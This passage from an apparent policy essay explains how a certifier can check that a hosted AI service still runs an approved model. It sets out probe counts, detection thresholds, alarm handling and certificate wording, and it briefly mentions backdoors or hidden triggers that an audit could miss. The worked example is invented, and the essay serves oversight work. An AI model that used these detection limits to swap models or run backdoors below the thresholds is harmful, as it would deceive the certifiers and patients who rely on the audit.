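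| Rules | Documents | File identity | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | the first assessment defines the expected changes | no role in deciding what is substantial | a new assessment after a substantial modification |
| US change control plans | the regulator approves the plan in advance | no central role | the maker tests each update as the plan requires |
| UN vehicle rules | a register of software versions | an identification number and integrity data | samples from production |

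A model certificate needs an advance plan for changes, a record like the vehicle register, and retesting. The plan can cover routine changes in serving software, and hashes can serve as the record. Retesting matters more for a hosted model than for a car, because an inspector can't plug a reader into the provider's servers without the provider's help.

### DeepSeek's changes in September 2026

A provider can openly replace an approved model with another. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash and announced that from 14 September it would answer all requests for its larger V4 Pro model with V4.1 Flash, at V4.1 Flash's lower prices. A certificate for V4 Pro at that address would have become void at the switch, when the substitution rate reached 100%.

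DeepSeek dropped the plan before it took effect. According to its *Change Log* (2026), users had asked it to keep V4 Pro. But the same release did retire V4 Flash, and requests for "deepseek-v4-flash" now go to V4.1 Flash. The new model has a different architecture and 552 billion weights, up from 284 billion, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026).

By most measures customers got a better model for less money, but an improvement can also invalidate an audit. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software security flaws, DeepSeek reported 76.7 for V4 Flash in July and 88.1 for V4.1 Flash. An auditor who had judged the old model too weak to help hackers much would have to reassess that risk for the new one.

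Providers routinely change a model without changing its name. According to its log, DeepSeek moved the name "deepseek-chat" to a new model or version 11 times between May 2024 and April 2026. On 17 October 2026, the company updated V4.1 Flash under the same name and at the same price. Riley (2026), in *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster*, notes that the company described this as a "minor update" in its model card. The score DeepSeek reported for the model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 31.2 to 42.3.

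The notice periods, four days for V4 Pro and none for V4 Flash, were too short for a new audit. A certifier should therefore require either a fixed version that stays available until the certificate expires or enough notice to audit the replacement. If the weights are public, as they are for these models, a customer can also move to another host that still runs the approved version, though that host will need its own certificate.

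### A worked example

The following plan is an illustration, with an invented service and invented test results. A health authority has approved a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines. A hosting company runs it on an open model with 30 billion weights. The auditor found that the model refuses 98% of a large pool of dangerous requests, such as questions about lethal doses. The authority is the certifier, and it proceeds as follows:

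1. Freeze the reference. The certifier hashes the weights and every other file that affects the answers, and records the settings. Optional safeguards need a fixed setting too. Since November 2026, for example, DeepSeek has offered a safety check that customers can turn on or leave off, so two customers using one model can get different protection.
2. Fix the legitimate configurations. The certifier allows two types of processor and two versions of the serving software, which makes four combinations, all in BF16 at temperature 1. It also bans live experiments on this service. Schnurr describes providers routinely sending randomly selected users to an updated model for comparison, and a certifier would see that as partial substitution.
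3. Agree on access. The provider returns log probabilities to every customer, lets users set the random seed, and keeps its routing records for 90 days.
4. Prepare the probes. The certifier collects ordinary patient questions and writes new dangerous requests. It publishes a few hundred examples so that the provider can find honest mistakes before the test. The rest stay secret, and the certifier uses each one only once.
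5. Run the acceptance test through ordinary paid accounts, then repeat the checks on a schedule.

The main test counts atypical answers, which the approved model would rarely give. In trial runs, the approved model gives atypical answers 0.5% of the time in its worst legitimate configuration. The certifier also tries five cheaper models that a provider might substitute, and the hardest to detect gives atypical answers 40% of the time. With 1,000 probes, a matching service produces about five atypical answers. Flagging the service at 12 or more gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%.

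The smallest substitution rate the test reliably detects is about 3.4%. At that rate, about 1.8% of all answers are atypical, which gives a 95% chance of reaching 12 atypical answers. If the approved model never gave an atypical answer, a single one would be enough to flag the service, and the smallest detectable rate would be 0.75% by the basic probe-count formula.

The second test uses 1,200 dangerous requests. The authority requires the service to comply with fewer than 4% of such requests, compared with 2% for the approved model. The service passes if it complies with no more than 36 of the 1,200. A service at the 4% limit passes less than 5% of the time, and one that matches the approved model's 2% rate fails less than 1% of the time.

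The third is an hourly comparison of log probabilities, meant to catch accidents and intruders. It uses 11 responses to a one-letter prompt, and its threshold is strict enough to keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%.

The costs in the table are based on V4.1 Flash's peak prices, which Yotta Labs gives as $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Each request is assumed to use 500 input tokens, including the system prompt, and 400 output tokens, except in the hourly check, where each request uses one output token.

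| Check | Schedule | Requests in the first year | Reliably detects | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical answers | at acceptance, then monthly | 13,000 | substitution of 3.4% or more by any of the five models | $8 |
| Dangerous requests | at acceptance, then after 3, 6 and 9 months | 4,800 | compliance with 4% or more | $3 |
| Log probabilities | hourly | 96,360 | depends on how far the change shifts the scores | $15 |

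The total is about $26, or $104 at V4 Pro's peak prices. Staff time costs far more. At one minute per answer, a person would need 80 hours to judge the 4,800 answers to dangerous requests. Detecting a substitution rate as low as 1% would take about 8,000 probes in each run. Those probes would cost only $5 in tokens, but the certifier would need eight times as many unused questions, and the extra traffic would make its accounts easier to spot.

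After the acceptance test, the certifier spreads each month's 1,000 questions evenly, about one every 44 minutes. It can raise the alarm as soon as the count of atypical answers reaches 12, without waiting for the end of the month. This doesn't change the false-alarm rate, because the count can only rise. If the provider replaced the model completely with the hardest substitute to detect, the alarm would come after about 22 hours on average. If only a tenth of requests went to that substitute, the alarm would take about eight days.

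Even if the service never changes, these checks together have up to a 14% chance of raising at least one alarm in the first year. The certifier therefore shouldn't withdraw the certificate after a single alarm, and needs to agree with the provider on how to respond before the first one occurs.

### After an alarm

The certifier should first save the answers, with their times and accounts, and repeat the test with fresh probes. For the atypical-answer test, the certifier can send another 1,000 questions over a day or two. The chance of two false alarms in a row is about 1 in 36,000, and if substitution continues at a rate of 3.4%, the second test will detect it 95% of the time. But passing the second test doesn't show that the right model was running earlier. The intruder's model at Prime Intellect was gone after 53 hours, and a test the following day would have found nothing wrong.

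The certifier then looks for an ordinary explanation in the provider's notices, its settings and the version of its serving software. If the provider says it has installed new processors, the certifier can run the approved model on the same type and see whether the scores shift the same way. If they do, the auditor can decide whether to add that configuration to the list, but only for future tests.

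If the change is still unexplained, the certifier asks for evidence from inside the deployment: hashes of the files on the servers, routing records for the suspect period, and seeds for recomputing a sample of answers. A private certifier gets these only if the contract provides for them. EU law gives more power to the European Commission's AI Office. For the systems it supervises directly, the Office can order a company to explain its system, give access to it and preserve data. It can also appoint outside auditors and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day that a company refuses to cooperate.

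What the certifier does with the certificate depends on the results:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Only the log probabilities shifted, and the provider shows that a permitted software update caused it | keep the certificate and record new reference values |
| Atypical answers exceed the limit twice, with no explanation | suspend until the inside evidence settles the cause |
| The service complies with far more dangerous requests than before | suspend at once and investigate afterwards |
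| The provider was running an unapproved configuration by mistake and has restored the approved one | renew after a full acceptance test with fresh probes |
| The provider has announced a different model | end the certificate at the switch and audit the new model |

Suspending a certificate over refusals before the investigation is finished will occasionally be unfair to a provider. But for a chatbot that patients ask about lethal doses, a few days offline is less harmful than waiting. A certifier of a translation service might reasonably wait.

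A new audit might be able to reuse some earlier results. Schnurr points out that under the EU's general guidance on product rules, a company doesn't need to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. This is easy to apply to a machine with a new motor, but it is hard to show that any aspect of a new or retrained language model is unaffected, because fine-tuning on one subject can affect answers on others.

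### What the certificate can say

If the service in the example passed with seven atypical answers and 25 compliant ones, the evidence would support a statement like this:

> From 1 to 7 March 2027 the certifier compared the chatbot at the address in Annex A with the approved model, whose file hashes are in Annex B. To match, the chatbot had to give the same distribution of answers as the approved model, with the four configurations in Annex C permitted. The certifier had ordinary customer access, with text and log probabilities. Of 1,000 answers to patient questions drawn at random from the pool in Annex D, seven were atypical, and the limit was 11. If any of the five models in Annex E had been answering 3.4% or more of such questions, the chatbot would have failed with at least 95% probability. The chatbot complied with 25 of 1,200 dangerous requests. A chatbot that complied with 4% or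 more would have passed less than 5% of the time. A matching chatbot would have failed one of these two tests about 1% of the time. These conclusions assume the provider handled the certifier's requests like any other customer's. They do not cover other substitute models, or changes that appear only on inputs outside the two pools. The certificate expires on 29 February 2028. It ends earlier if the provider changes anything in Annex B or C, and the certifier may suspend it after an alarm.

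A certificate would overclaim if it said only, "This service runs the approved model and is safe for patients." The word "runs" implies that the certifier verified which files produce the answers, when it compared only outputs. The present tense has no end date, so a customer could still rely on the sentence after the provider had switched models. The sentence also omits the fault domain, which here is the approved model in four configurations, alone or mixed with one of five others, so a reader might assume that the certifier had ruled out every possible substitute, including a model with a hidden trigger.

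The word "safe" is the worst part, because the tests compared the service with the approved model and did not repeat the audit. If the two match, the audit's findings apply to the served model, and so do its mistakes. The approved model complied with 2% of the dangerous requests, so a perfect match will too. If the auditor overlooked a backdoor, or missed faults by using a poor set of medical questions, the matching model has those faults too, and more probes of this kind will not reveal them.

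An audit can also go out of date while the model stays the same. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how closely to watch them afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its model, as its approved plan allows. The second system's files haven't changed and would pass any test of a match, but its warnings may get worse because the scores it receives no longer mean what they did at the time of the audit.
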